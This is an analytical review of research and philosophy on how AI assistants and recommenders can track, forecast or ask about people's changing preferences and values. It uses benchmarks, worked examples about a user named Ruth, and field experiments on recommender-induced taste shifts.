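Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences, and varied what the models could read before answering.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
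| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The models used a new preference better when they read it than when they had to infer it from an event. Adding one sentence in which the user says what she now prefers raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. Removing everything irrelevant from the long history didn't help, so finding the evidence in it was not the main problem.

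This conclusion is solid for GPT-6 Astra, because an irrelevant sentence in the same place, about clearing out an email inbox, made practically no difference. For Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence raised the score by 4.6 points (confidence interval 0 to 9.2), so some of its 11-point gain may be unrelated to the sentence's content.

Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong. It seems to have interpreted most of the replies correctly, since in a separate check on single replies it named the preference each one reflected 82% of the time. It may have been choosing the reply it judged best for anyone in that situation, and the way the questions were selected would have made that reply wrong most of the time.

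To check that the questions had sensible answers, Li and colleagues gave 60 of them to three human annotators. The annotators saw the user's earlier preference and what she had said about the event, then chose her new preference from five possibilities. The majority chose the intended one for 86.7% of the questions, and all three chose it for 42. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% on those 42 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%. Stating the change raised their scores to 57.1% and 83.3%. The annotators had an easier task because they knew which preference and event to think about. Still, their agreement on the 42 questions shows that the right answer was often fairly obvious to people once they had the event in front of them.

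For 109 of the 200 questions, the user had not yet expressed the new preference in any conversation, so the event was the only evidence of the change. These questions come closest to testing anticipation. Given the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 20.2% of the time, no better than guessing, while Gemini 4 Argon chose correctly 51.4% of the time. At least one current model can therefore often infer a changed preference before the user expresses it.

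It may not be able to do this for real people. A language model invented each event together with the changes it caused, following instructions to make the two causally connected. Real events have less predictable effects. One new chief executive might want quick, direct answers, while another might miss having time to think and want longer discussions.

### How often interests really change

Forecasts also depend heavily on how common changes are. In *PersonaMem-v3*, a test for personalised assistants based on real social media use, 77% of sustained interests lasted, 13% faded, 8% were new interests that grew, and 1% were brief bursts.

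These shares cover only 30 days, which is too short to separate a lasting change from a busy month. They also describe simulated users rather than real individuals. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each simulated user from that pool. An interest could seem to fade because the pool's members were active at different times.

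Other developers assume far more change. In PersonaMem-Evo, part of *EvoArena (2026)*, about 85% of eligible preferences have one to five planned changes. This is a reasonable way to get plenty of test cases, but a model that learned how often people change from such data would probably drop old preferences too quickly.

*PersonaMem-v3* also tests whether assistants stop using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, once it has expired. GPT-5.5 did best when it kept revising a written summary of the user, relying on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases. With Mem0, a memory system that retrieves stored facts resembling the question, it did so in 51.4%. A stored fact about cruises closely matches a question about holidays even after the user has taken the cruise.

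### What an event adds to a trend

A forecaster could learn from Ruth's choir audition, but not from her listening history, when her taste might change, which part of it might change, and in which direction.

For an ordinary planned event, however, the best forecast of a preference may still be close to its current rating. In the 160-person study, 17.5% of events met the standard for a change, and in those events an average of 2.61 of the six linked ratings moved by at least three points. The chance that a particular linked preference moved that much was therefore about 7.6%. These moves averaged 3.64 points. Even if a forecaster always knew their direction, they would justify shifting the average forecast by only 0.28 points on a seven-point scale.

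The event may be more useful as a warning that a persistence forecast could soon fail. Its value as a warning depends on how often people's ratings change without such an event. If ratings changed enough to meet the same standard in only 5% of uneventful fortnights, a planned event would make a change 3.5 times as likely. If they did so in 17%, knowing about the event would add almost nothing. The study had no comparison group, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

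Some life events are far more informative than average. The Airbnb guests who began filtering for cribs had given no sign of it in the previous year's searches, but anyone who knew they were expecting a baby could have predicted it, because a baby creates a practical need. It is much harder to foresee how parenthood will change what someone enjoys or cares about, and some philosophers doubt that people can know this in advance even about themselves.

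Li and colleagues' dataset would allow a direct test on real people. A language model could forecast each participant's next ratings twice, first from their past ratings alone and then with the description of the planned event added. The difference in accuracy would show how much the description helps. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation (2026)* describes a similar design for people's confidence in the economy. The researchers surveyed the same 1,034 Americans in September, October and November 2026, after the language model's training data ended, and built a simulated version of each person from the September answers alone. The later surveys also recorded major events and changes in income, so a study of tastes with this design could check whether forecasts fail mainly for people whose lives have changed.

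## Following, forecasting or asking: how a value learner can keep up

In July, an assistant that manages Ruth's evenings has to decide whether to renew her season ticket for jazz concerts. It has seen the choir audition in her calendar, but her choices haven't changed yet. The assistant could keep acting on her present taste and update its estimate when her choices change. It could forecast what she will want in the autumn and act on that, or it could ask her.

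### Detecting a change after it happens

A change point is the place in a choice record where one pattern of choices gives way to another. In *Modeling the Dynamics of User Preferences for Sequence-Aware Recommendation*, Eskandanian and Mobasher use a hidden Markov model to look for change points in music logs. This works like a Markov chain, but its transition table covers a few unobserved states instead of items, and each state has its own probabilities for the items a person might choose. A program learns both sets of probabilities from everyone's histories, then works out the most likely sequence of states behind each person's choices.

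Suppose there are two states. In the jazz state 5% of a listener's plays are choral, in the choral state 60% are, and the chance of switching states between one play and the next is 1%. Ruth has been in the jazz state, and now she plays a choral piece. The probability that she has switched is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = 0.11$$

A second choral piece in a row raises the probability to 61%, and a third raises it to 95%. A service that waits for 90% before changing its recommendations therefore needs three choral plays, while one that waits for 50% needs only two. A listener who is still in the jazz state will play two choral pieces in a row about 2.5 times in every 1,000 plays, but three in a row only about once in 8,000. A lower threshold therefore shortens the lag but causes more false alarms. No useful threshold removes the lag, because the probability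 stays below 2% until Ruth plays something choral.

Eskandanian and Mobasher tested their detector by joining parts of two Spotify playlists and measuring how far the estimated change point was from the join. It came closer than three simpler methods, one of which was random guessing. But the detector read the whole sequence, including everything after the join, so the test doesn't show how many plays a live service would need to detect a change. A join between two playlists is probably also sharper than most changes of taste.

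They then cut each history at its change points, treated each piece as a separate person in a matrix factorisation, and based recommendations on the latest piece. Old choices still helped the program learn which albums go together, but no longer affected the estimate of current taste. This fits Koren's finding that discarding old ratings does harm. On logs from Last.fm, the top recommendation was right 28.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% without the cuts.

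A detector can also mistake inconsistency for change, which is a serious problem when the subject is values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning, considering fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. Others varied without any clear pattern.

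Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Choices alone don't show what caused a change. Waiting for more choices helps to rule out inattention, but it also makes the system slower to adapt.

### Selective forgetting and exploration

A system that acts on its estimates also affects the evidence it gets next. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) built a system that picks sentences from product reviews, summarises them for a shopper and receives a rating of the summary. They simulated a shopper whose interest shifted gradually from one aspect of beauty products to another. The system's estimate lagged because each rating arrived only after a summary. A version that always picked the highest-scoring sentences recovered less well than one that picked partly at random, probably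 because it kept showing sentences about the old interest and so got little feedback on the new one.

Trying options that don't look best, in order to learn about them, is known as exploration. It wastes effort on people whose tastes are stable. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a system that explores more for the people it has recently predicted badly. It chooses one of four answers to a person's question, each from a different language model, and sees only the rating of the answer it chose. It picks the answer with the highest value of

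$$\mu_k + \gamma\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating of answer $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the system's uncertainty about that rating, $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of recent errors for person $u$, and $\gamma$ is a constant. When the errors are small, PEARL picks the answer with the best predicted rating.

The running average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error. If it were 0.1 and PEARL then misjudged a rating by 0.6, it would rise to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the weight on uncertain answers would more than quadruple. This reaction is fast but comes only after a bad answer, and a single careless rating would have the same effect. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy call the trigger reactive.

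The second part of PEARL is selective forgetting. Suppose that Ruth used to like long, formal answers and now wants short, formal ones. A system that discounts everything it knows about her will have to relearn her liking for formality, which never changed. PEARL represents each pairing of a person and an answer by a list of numbers, $g$, and computes uncertainty from a matrix $A^{-1}$:

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{g_k^{\top} A^{-1} g_k}, \qquad A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\mu)^2\, g\,g^{\top}$$

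PEARL applies the second formula when the gap between the actual rating $r$ and the predicted rating $\mu$ is larger than the person's running average. The constant $\eta$ sets how much uncertainty increases. If the misjudged answer has 1 for length and 0 for formality, uncertainty about length increases and uncertainty about formality doesn't change.

The test used ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated a change of preference by reversing some people's ratings, so that their favourite answers became their lowest rated. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. The greedy system keeps learning but never explores deliberately.

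| People with reversed ratings | PEARL | PEARL without forgetting | Greedy | No updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 |

Updating at all makes the biggest difference. With 75% of people reversed, a system that never updates does worse than picking answers at random, which scores 0.537. PEARL scores a further 0.040 above the greedy system when half the people change, and loses almost nothing when nobody does. A system that forgets everything equally, using only a sliding window of recent observations, scores at most 0.560 with half the people reversed, barely above random choice.

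The simulation doesn't test the situation that motivates selective forgetting, though. Unlike Ruth's switch from long answers to short ones, reversing all of a person's ratings leaves no unchanged preferences for PEARL to preserve. The gains also required repeated passes through the same interactions. After one pass, PEARL led the greedy system by an insignificant 0.004 when ratings were reversed for half the people, but trailed it by 0.013 when they were reversed for a quarter.

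Exploration can also make a system perform worse at first. In another simulation, 75% of people changed gradually over the first three passes and then stayed the same. The greedy system did better on the first pass (0.664 against 0.648) and was still slightly ahead on the third, but PEARL was ahead by the tenth (0.641 against 0.605). PEARL without selective forgetting reached 0.639, so nearly all of that lead came from exploring.

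### Giving old comparisons less weight

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same request and pick one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these comparisons to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. It normally ignores their dates. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) give older comparisons less weight:

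$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma(h_i)$$

The number $h_i$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. The function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that people would pick the preferred answer. The comparison was made at time $t_i$, the present is $T$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old comparisons lose weight.

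Suppose ten comparisons made a year before the latest batch favour long answers, and five in the latest batch favour short ones. Ordinary DPO counts all fifteen equally and learns that people prefer long answers 67% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per month, each older comparison counts for 0.9¹² = 0.28. The weighted totals are 2.8 for long answers and 5 for short ones, so the model learns that people prefer short answers 64% of the time.

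Son and colleagues report that their method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. They created the drift themselves, for example by switching from one automatic judge of answers to another partway through the data. These tests show that discounting helps when preferences change in this way, but Koren found that it made predictions of real film ratings worse. A developer would need to test values of $\gamma$ on later comparisons from real people before choosing one.

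The method also estimates only current preferences. The model stays fixed after training, so it makes a persistence forecast for everyone who uses it afterwards. If a company collects its comparisons from different people each year, the apparent drift may be a change in who answered.

*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single conversation. It weights training comparisons by the turn they come from and varies how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. This could help an assistant follow a user's latest request when it conflicts with an earlier one, but this method too reacts to something the user has already said.

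### Forecasting values from nine centuries of text

An AI system that follows people's current values may reinforce their moral mistakes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore propose in *ProgressGym* that AI systems learn how values have changed through history, to anticipate moral progress. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all in English. They then trained language models on each century's text, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of that time.

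To compare values, they gave each model moral dilemmas and questions about worldviews, then condensed its answers into a profile of 19 numbers. Some numbers measure how likely the model is to follow a rule such as "do not deceive" when moral rules conflict, and others measure how much weight it gives to values like loyalty or fairness. Two profiles have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction.

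In the task PG-Follow, an AI system sees the preferences of one century after another and scores points for matching each century as it arrives. A perfect score is 8. In PG-Predict it sees the same preferences, but scores more for matching later centuries, and a perfect score is 45. (A third task, PG-Coevolve, lets the system influence the values it is learning.)

The simplest method retrains the system on the current century's preferences, which amounts to a persistence forecast. The extrapolating methods first calculate what the preferences $\tilde\omega$ will be up to $K$ centuries ahead, using the rule

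$$\nabla^M \tilde\omega_i = 0$$

where $\nabla$ means taking the difference between one century and the one before, and $M$ is how many times to do so. With $M = 2$, the rule continues a straight line, and the forecast for the next century is $2\omega_n - \omega_{n-1}$. Qiu and colleagues are inconsistent about $M$, however. By this formula $M = 1$ gives persistence, while a theorem in their appendix makes $M = 1$ a straight line and $M = 2$ a parabola.

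Each preference in the data is either +1 or −1, depending on which of two answers the century's model prefers. The forecast extends a straight line through the two latest centuries in the data. If a preference went from −1 to +1, the line predicts 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3. If it was +1 in both centuries, the line predicts 1. The forecast always has the same sign as the latest preference, so it can't predict a reversal that hasn't happened yet. The forecast only makes the system train harder on preferences that changed recently.

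A parabola can predict a reversal, but not a very plausible one. If a preference was −1 in one century and +1 in the next two, the parabola predicts −1 for the century after that, just because the preference stopped rising.

The table shows the better of two versions of each method. Besides DPO, Qiu and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and then trains the AI system to produce outputs that this model predicts people will prefer.

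| Method | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Extrapolation, $K = M = 1$ | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 |
| Extrapolation, $K = M = 2$ | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 |

The best score on the prediction task, 31.68, came from a system that didn't extrapolate. With DPO, extrapolating lowered the score by 1% to 5%. With RLHF, it raised the score considerably, but it also did so on PG-Follow, which involves no forecasting. Qiu and colleagues attribute this unexpected result to stability. Repeated training sometimes ruined a model's ability to follow instructions, and the model then scored zero for that round. The gains with RLHF may therefore have little to do with forecasting. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and invite others to submit better algorithms.

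### Whether later values are better

PG-Predict rewards closeness to later centuries. For each century, it finds the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. With only two centuries, a system whose profile has a similarity of 0.9 to the earlier and 0.7 to the later scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. If the similarities are swapped, it scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

This approach assumes that later values are better, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as value-neutral because it doesn't specify in advance which direction is progress. Atlantic slavery expanded greatly between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. If English texts became more accepting of it as it did, a system would score higher by becoming more accepting too. A forecast of where values are heading is useful, but showing that an AI system should adopt those values before people do requires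 a separate moral argument.

Nine centuries also provide only eight century-to-century changes, and few turning points. In a separate analysis of the texts, religious content peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. Extending the earlier rise would have predicted still more religious content. A model can't learn what usually precedes a reversal from one or two examples, and there is no second human history to test it on. Qiu and colleagues add that new moral concepts seem to drive much of moral progress, and extending old trends is unlikely to produce them.

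The models also represent historical people imperfectly. All of them started from Llama 3, a modern language model, and another modern model had cleaned the texts and put older English into present-day English. The kinds of documents that survive also differ between centuries, which may explain some of the apparent change in values. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and they later trained a second set to reflect those trends better.

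Even a perfect history of a population's values would be little help in predicting how one person's will change. Suppose the share of people who think eating meat is wrong rises from 10% to 30% over forty years. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if older people die and younger people grow up with different views. Or many adults could have changed their minds. The population figures are the same in both cases, but a given adult's chance of changing is zero in the first and substantial in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

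Population history can still suggest which changes are possible and roughly how fast a society changes. That may help a developer choose defaults for people who will use a system in twenty years, but it is at most a starting point for an assistant that serves Ruth.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a person's preference has changed to a known alternative. Acting on the wrong preference costs 1, whichever way the mistake goes, and a question costs $c$ in time and annoyance. If the person always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

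- $p$ for acting on the old preference;
- $1-p$ for acting on the new one;
- $c$ for asking.

The assistant should ask when $c$ is less than both $p$ and $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.175, the share of planned events that seemed to change people's preferences in the HorizonBench study, it should ask when $c$ is less than 0.175. For example, if a wrong song wastes five seconds, a question is worthwhile only if it takes less than 0.9 seconds, so a music service should play a song without asking.

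Mistakes often have unequal costs. Let $a$ be the cost of acting on the old preference when it has changed, and $b$ the cost of acting on the new one when it hasn't. The assistant should then ask when

$$c < \min\big(p\,a,\ (1-p)\,b\big)$$

The next table keeps $p$ at 0.175.

| Cost of missing a change ($a$) | Cost of wrongly assuming one ($b$) | Best action without asking | Ask if a question costs less than |
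|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Keep to the old preference | 0.175 |
| 10 | 1 | Act on the new preference | 0.825 |
| 1 | 10 | Keep to the old preference | 0.175 |
| 10 | 10 | Keep to the old preference | 1.75 |

Ruth's season ticket resembles the second row. Suppose an unused ticket wastes £200, while waiting to renew loses her a £20 early discount. The expected cost of renewing now is 0.175 × £200 = £35, and that of waiting is 0.825 × £20 = £16.50. If the assistant doesn't ask her, it should let the discount go, even though she will probably still want the jazz. Asking her is better if the interruption costs her less than £16.50, which it surely does.

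Answers can be wrong too. With equal losses of 1, an assistant that follows an answer with an error rate of $e$ has an expected loss of $c + e$. The kidney study gives a rough idea of how large $e$ might be for hard moral choices, if a person's usual answer is the right one. If $e$ is 6%, asking is worthwhile when $c$ is below 0.175 − 0.06 = 0.115. If $e$ is 20%, asking is never worthwhile, because even if the person said that their preference had changed, the probability of a real change would be only 46%, and the assistant should still act on the old preference. A better question, or giving the person time to reflect, would be more useful than a quick answer.

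### Choosing between the designs

Updating suits decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse. A music service gets feedback within minutes, and noticing a change in taste a few songs late does little harm. Updating works less well for irreversible actions, and for values, because choices are weak evidence of what someone values.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when the action has to come before the change, the person can't give a useful answer in time, and the forecast has beaten persistence on real people. A travel site that knows a guest is expecting a baby could reasonably show cots for next summer, since a wrong guess would do the guest little harm. The ProgressGym results do not support acting on a forecast of someone's values.

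Asking is best when mistakes are serious and questions are rare. It works better for present preferences than for future ones, since people probably underestimate how much they will change. In July, Ruth can tell the assistant that she has an audition and would be busy on Thursdays if she got in, but she may not know how much she would still care about jazz. If the assistant can postpone the purchase until September, or buy a refundable ticket, it can ask again when she knows more.

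The designs can also be combined. After Ruth's first choral play, the hidden Markov model estimates an 11% chance of a change, far too low to justify replacing her recommendations. But if a wrong estimate carries a loss of 1 and a question a loss of 0.05, it is worth asking her without waiting for two more plays. Similarly, a forecast too crude to act on can still justify a question. If asking about the concerts costs Ruth the equivalent of £5 and she answers reliably, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a change is between 2.5% and 75%.

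## Which preferences to serve when a person changes, or when the system changes them

Suppose the assistant correctly forecasts in July that Ruth will prefer choral music to jazz by October. If it is buying concert tickets for October, it should go by her October taste. In a similar example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), someone likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to deliver a tub on Friday. The person should clearly choose chocolate. They value the same thing all week, the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that provides it changes.

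The forecast helps less when the decision determines what Ruth will value. Suppose the choir offers her a place, and its rehearsals clash with the jazz concerts. On some common scale, she now values a year of choir evenings at 2 and a year of jazz evenings at 6. She will still value the jazz at 6 if she declines, but she will come to value the choir at 18 if she joins.

Pettigrew gives numbers for Aneri's choice between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She doesn't much want a life of following orders, but she has read that police training makes people value conformity more.

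### Serving present preferences

Ruth should decline by her present values, and an assistant that serves those values would renew her jazz ticket. One reason to respect present values is that a person who drops them whenever others would be easier to satisfy hardly seems to hold them at all. Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children instead. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the commitment even though his forecast is correct.

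The main objection is that this rule is too conservative. If Ruth always acted on her present values, she would have no reason to try anything that might improve them. A defender can reply that people also have preferences about their preferences. If Ruth wishes she loved choral music, serving her present preferences includes helping her come to love it. Pettigrew accepts this reply for some cases, but points out that these higher-level preferences can change too. Ruth might be content as a jazz lover now and equally content as a choral singer next year.

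A person's present preferences also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. An assistant that serves her present preferences has to accept both instructions, which makes the first one pointless.

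### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves at different times, with the present self making decisions on behalf of them all. The value of an option is a weighted average of how much each self values the life that the option leads to:

$$V(\text{option}) = \alpha_0 U_0 + \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2$$

Here $U_0$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the values that the past, present and future selves place on that life, and the weights $\alpha$ add up to one. Ruth's past self agrees with her present self about both options, so declining is worth 6 whatever the weights. Joining is worth $2(\alpha_0 + \alpha_1) + 18\alpha_2$. With equal weights this comes to 7.3, so she should join. If her future self has a weight of 0.2, it comes to 5.2, so she should decline. The two options are equally good when her future self's weight is one quarter.

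Equal weights face what Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Someone in an oppressive society could either work to change it or learn to approve of it. Under equal weights, they should learn to approve of it if that would bring enough satisfaction. Pettigrew responds by giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's. This also protects Fernando, because the more strongly his future self opposes the donation, the less that self's opinion counts.

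An assistant would therefore need more than a forecast. The forecast gives the 18, but Ruth's decision depends just as much on how much weight her future self should get, which no record of her choices contains. The values also have to be on a common scale, and some philosophers doubt that values can be meaningfully compared even between selves of one person.

The answer can even depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. How much he likes each possibility will change as he learns more about her. If the calculation treats adoption as a single outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it treats the two kinds of child separately, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew replies that one level of description must be right for the calculation,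 but a programmer would still have to work out which.

### Why later approval is not enough

Pettigrew argues against avoiding the weights by asking whether Ruth will be glad that she joined, because that question leaves out her present values and compares the wrong things. He imagines two pills. One makes a person love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less.

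A restaurant offers two menus, the first pill followed by sorbet or the second pill followed by chocolate. Diners who choose the first menu will wish they had the chocolate, while those who choose the second will be glad they don't have the sorbet. Yet the first menu is obviously better, because those diners end up eating a dessert they love.

For Ruth, the relevant comparison is between how much she would value the choir after joining and how much she would value jazz after declining. A satisfaction survey of choir members doesn't allow that comparison, because it leaves out everyone who declined.

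### When nobody can know the value in advance

Pettigrew's calculation assumes that Ruth can assign a numerical value to life in the choir. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't do this for some choices. Paul's main example is having a first child. She compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can learn all the science of colour there, but she can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it.

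Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person has to undergo it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it also changes the person deeply, for instance by replacing their core preferences. She argues that choosing rationally requires assigning at least a rough value to each outcome. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. They can't know this before having one, so they can't assign that outcome a value, and neither choice is rational if they make it on this basis. Their present preferences can't settle the choice, because they don't know how the outcome bears on those preferences.

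Perhaps singing in a choir would be like this for Ruth, though much milder. A natural reply is to treat the unknown value as another uncertainty. Pettigrew supposes that 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. A prospective parent who expects to be like these parents can calculate an expected value of −0.8 and compare it with the value of staying childless. A system that learns from other people's histories would do the same.

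Paul objects that people who decide this way are alienated from the decision, because they rely on data about others instead of their own perspective. Pettigrew answers that he would consult the data only because they are evidence about what he himself would value.

Sarah Moss, another philosopher whose work Pettigrew discusses, has a different objection. She thinks rational decisions need probabilities that amount to knowledge, and that a probability taken from a broad group doesn't qualify. Ruth belongs to many groups, such as jazz lovers, new singers and pianists, and their experiences of choirs may differ a lot. If Moss is right, her objection applies to almost any forecast that predicts one person's values from other people's.

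In *Transformative Choices*, Chang doubts that Paul's cases pose any difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice. Even if Chang is right, an assistant has a practical reason to be cautious in them. Ruth can use her own experience to correct its guess about a song, but not its guess about a way of life unfamiliar to her.

### Working towards a value

Ruth might also join the choir because she suspects that choral music has something in it she can't yet hear. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this aspiration. An aspirant works to acquire a value that she only partly grasps. Her reasons are "proleptic", meaning that she can appreciate one part of them now, but only the person she is trying to become will fully understand the rest. Ruth may go to the first rehearsals for the company and hope to learn to love the music.

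Callard is responding to a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Ruth's new value follows from values she already has, she hasn't really created anything new in herself. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to her. Callard answers by reversing the usual order of authority, so that the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up to it. Ordinary causes, such as Ruth's present desires and efforts, still produce the later self, so nothing acts backwards in time.

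The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* argues that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, not a desire for it, and so have no reason to pursue it. Callard can reply with her view that people can partly appreciate a value and be inclined to appreciate it more. But this makes aspiration hard to recognise from outside. In September, Ruth might skip the choral recordings and play jazz whether she is an aspirant or a bored beginner.

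A service that follows her choices would then offer more jazz and make her project harder. A helpful assistant would need to know that she is trying to change, and it should leave the work to her. Callard compares an aspirant with a child learning to ride a bicycle, who relies on the helper less and less, whereas a patient can leave the cure to the doctor.

An accurate forecast that Ruth will love choral music doesn't show that she aspires to love it. She could acquire that taste through months of effort or because a service kept playing it to her. On Callard's view, the taste would be her own achievement only if she had worked for it.

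### What someone will want, and what they would want if better informed

Some people hope that an AI system could avoid choosing between selves by finding out what a person really wants. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known proposal of this kind, would have an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky had humanity as a whole in mind, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

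Despite the word "extrapolated", this is very different from forecasting. Suppose Ruth believes that the choir sings only the hymns she disliked at school. An accurate forecast is that she will turn down the place. But her extrapolated preference is to accept, because the choir mostly sings folk songs and she would want the place if she knew that.

A music service may correctly predict that if it keeps playing, Ruth will want to keep listening until two in the morning, even though with a clear head she would want it to stop at eleven. Better forecasting can't resolve this conflict, because the forecast is already right.

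Evidence also bears on the two questions differently. In the autumn, an evaluator can check whether Ruth wanted what the forecast predicted, but nobody can observe what she would want if she were fully informed. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose ideal judge would have to know everything. They also doubt that each person has a single "true" set of preferences for such a method to find.

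A more modest version corrects one mistake at a time. For example, the assistant can tell Ruth what the choir sings and see whether she changes her mind. But telling her also influences her, and the forecast that she would decline held only if nobody told her.

### When a forecast produces the taste it predicts

All of the cases so far leave out any effect the forecast might have on the person. But a recommender acts on its forecasts, and people can come to like what it keeps offering them.

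Jazz made up 30% of Ruth's listening for pleasure in July. Suppose that, left alone, it would stay at 30%. The service extrapolates the earlier rise, predicts 40% for the autumn, and makes 40% of its suggestions jazz. Suppose also that each month her taste moves halfway from its current level to the share she is offered:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.5\,(f - s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the share of jazz that she would choose and $f$ is the share that the service predicts and offers.

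| Month | Ruth's taste with the service | Apparent error | Ruth's taste left alone | Error about Ruth left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 30% | 10 points | 30% | 10 points |
| August | 35% | 5 points | 30% | 10 points |
| September | 37.5% | 2.5 points | 30% | 10 points |

After two steps, the apparent error has fallen by three quarters, although the forecast hasn't changed and was wrong about what Ruth would have liked without it. A forecast of 80% would also have appeared to improve every month, with its error falling from 50 points to 25 and then 12.5, so the shrinking error isn't evidence that the service understood her.

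An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system predicting or serving them. It can make a model appear to anticipate change, even on a test that splits the data by date. To detect whether its jazz suggestions have caused such a shift, a music service would have to withhold them from randomly chosen listeners, then later compare what those listeners and the others choose without any suggestions.

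### What field experiments have found

Recommenders clearly change what people consume, but there is much less evidence that they change tastes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the more relevant experiments, in which Spotify gave some users podcast suggestions based on the music they played and gave others podcasts that were popular with people of a similar age and background. The personalised suggestions raised podcast streams by 28.9% and made the average user's podcasts 11.5% less diverse.

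The experiment also affected what people streamed from parts of the app it had not altered. This is some evidence that their tastes changed, since they were choosing without the experimental suggestions in front of them. But they may just have started a series and gone back for the next episode.

The largest experiments concern political attitudes, and some found no significant effect. Around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* that after three months, these users were spending much less time on the platforms and seeing different material, but their political attitudes had not changed significantly.

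An experiment on X suggests one reason to be careful with this result, which is that removing an algorithm may not undo a change it caused earlier. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that turning the ranked feed on for seven weeks moved people's views on some current issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no comparable effect. People who had used the ranked feed had followed new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with.

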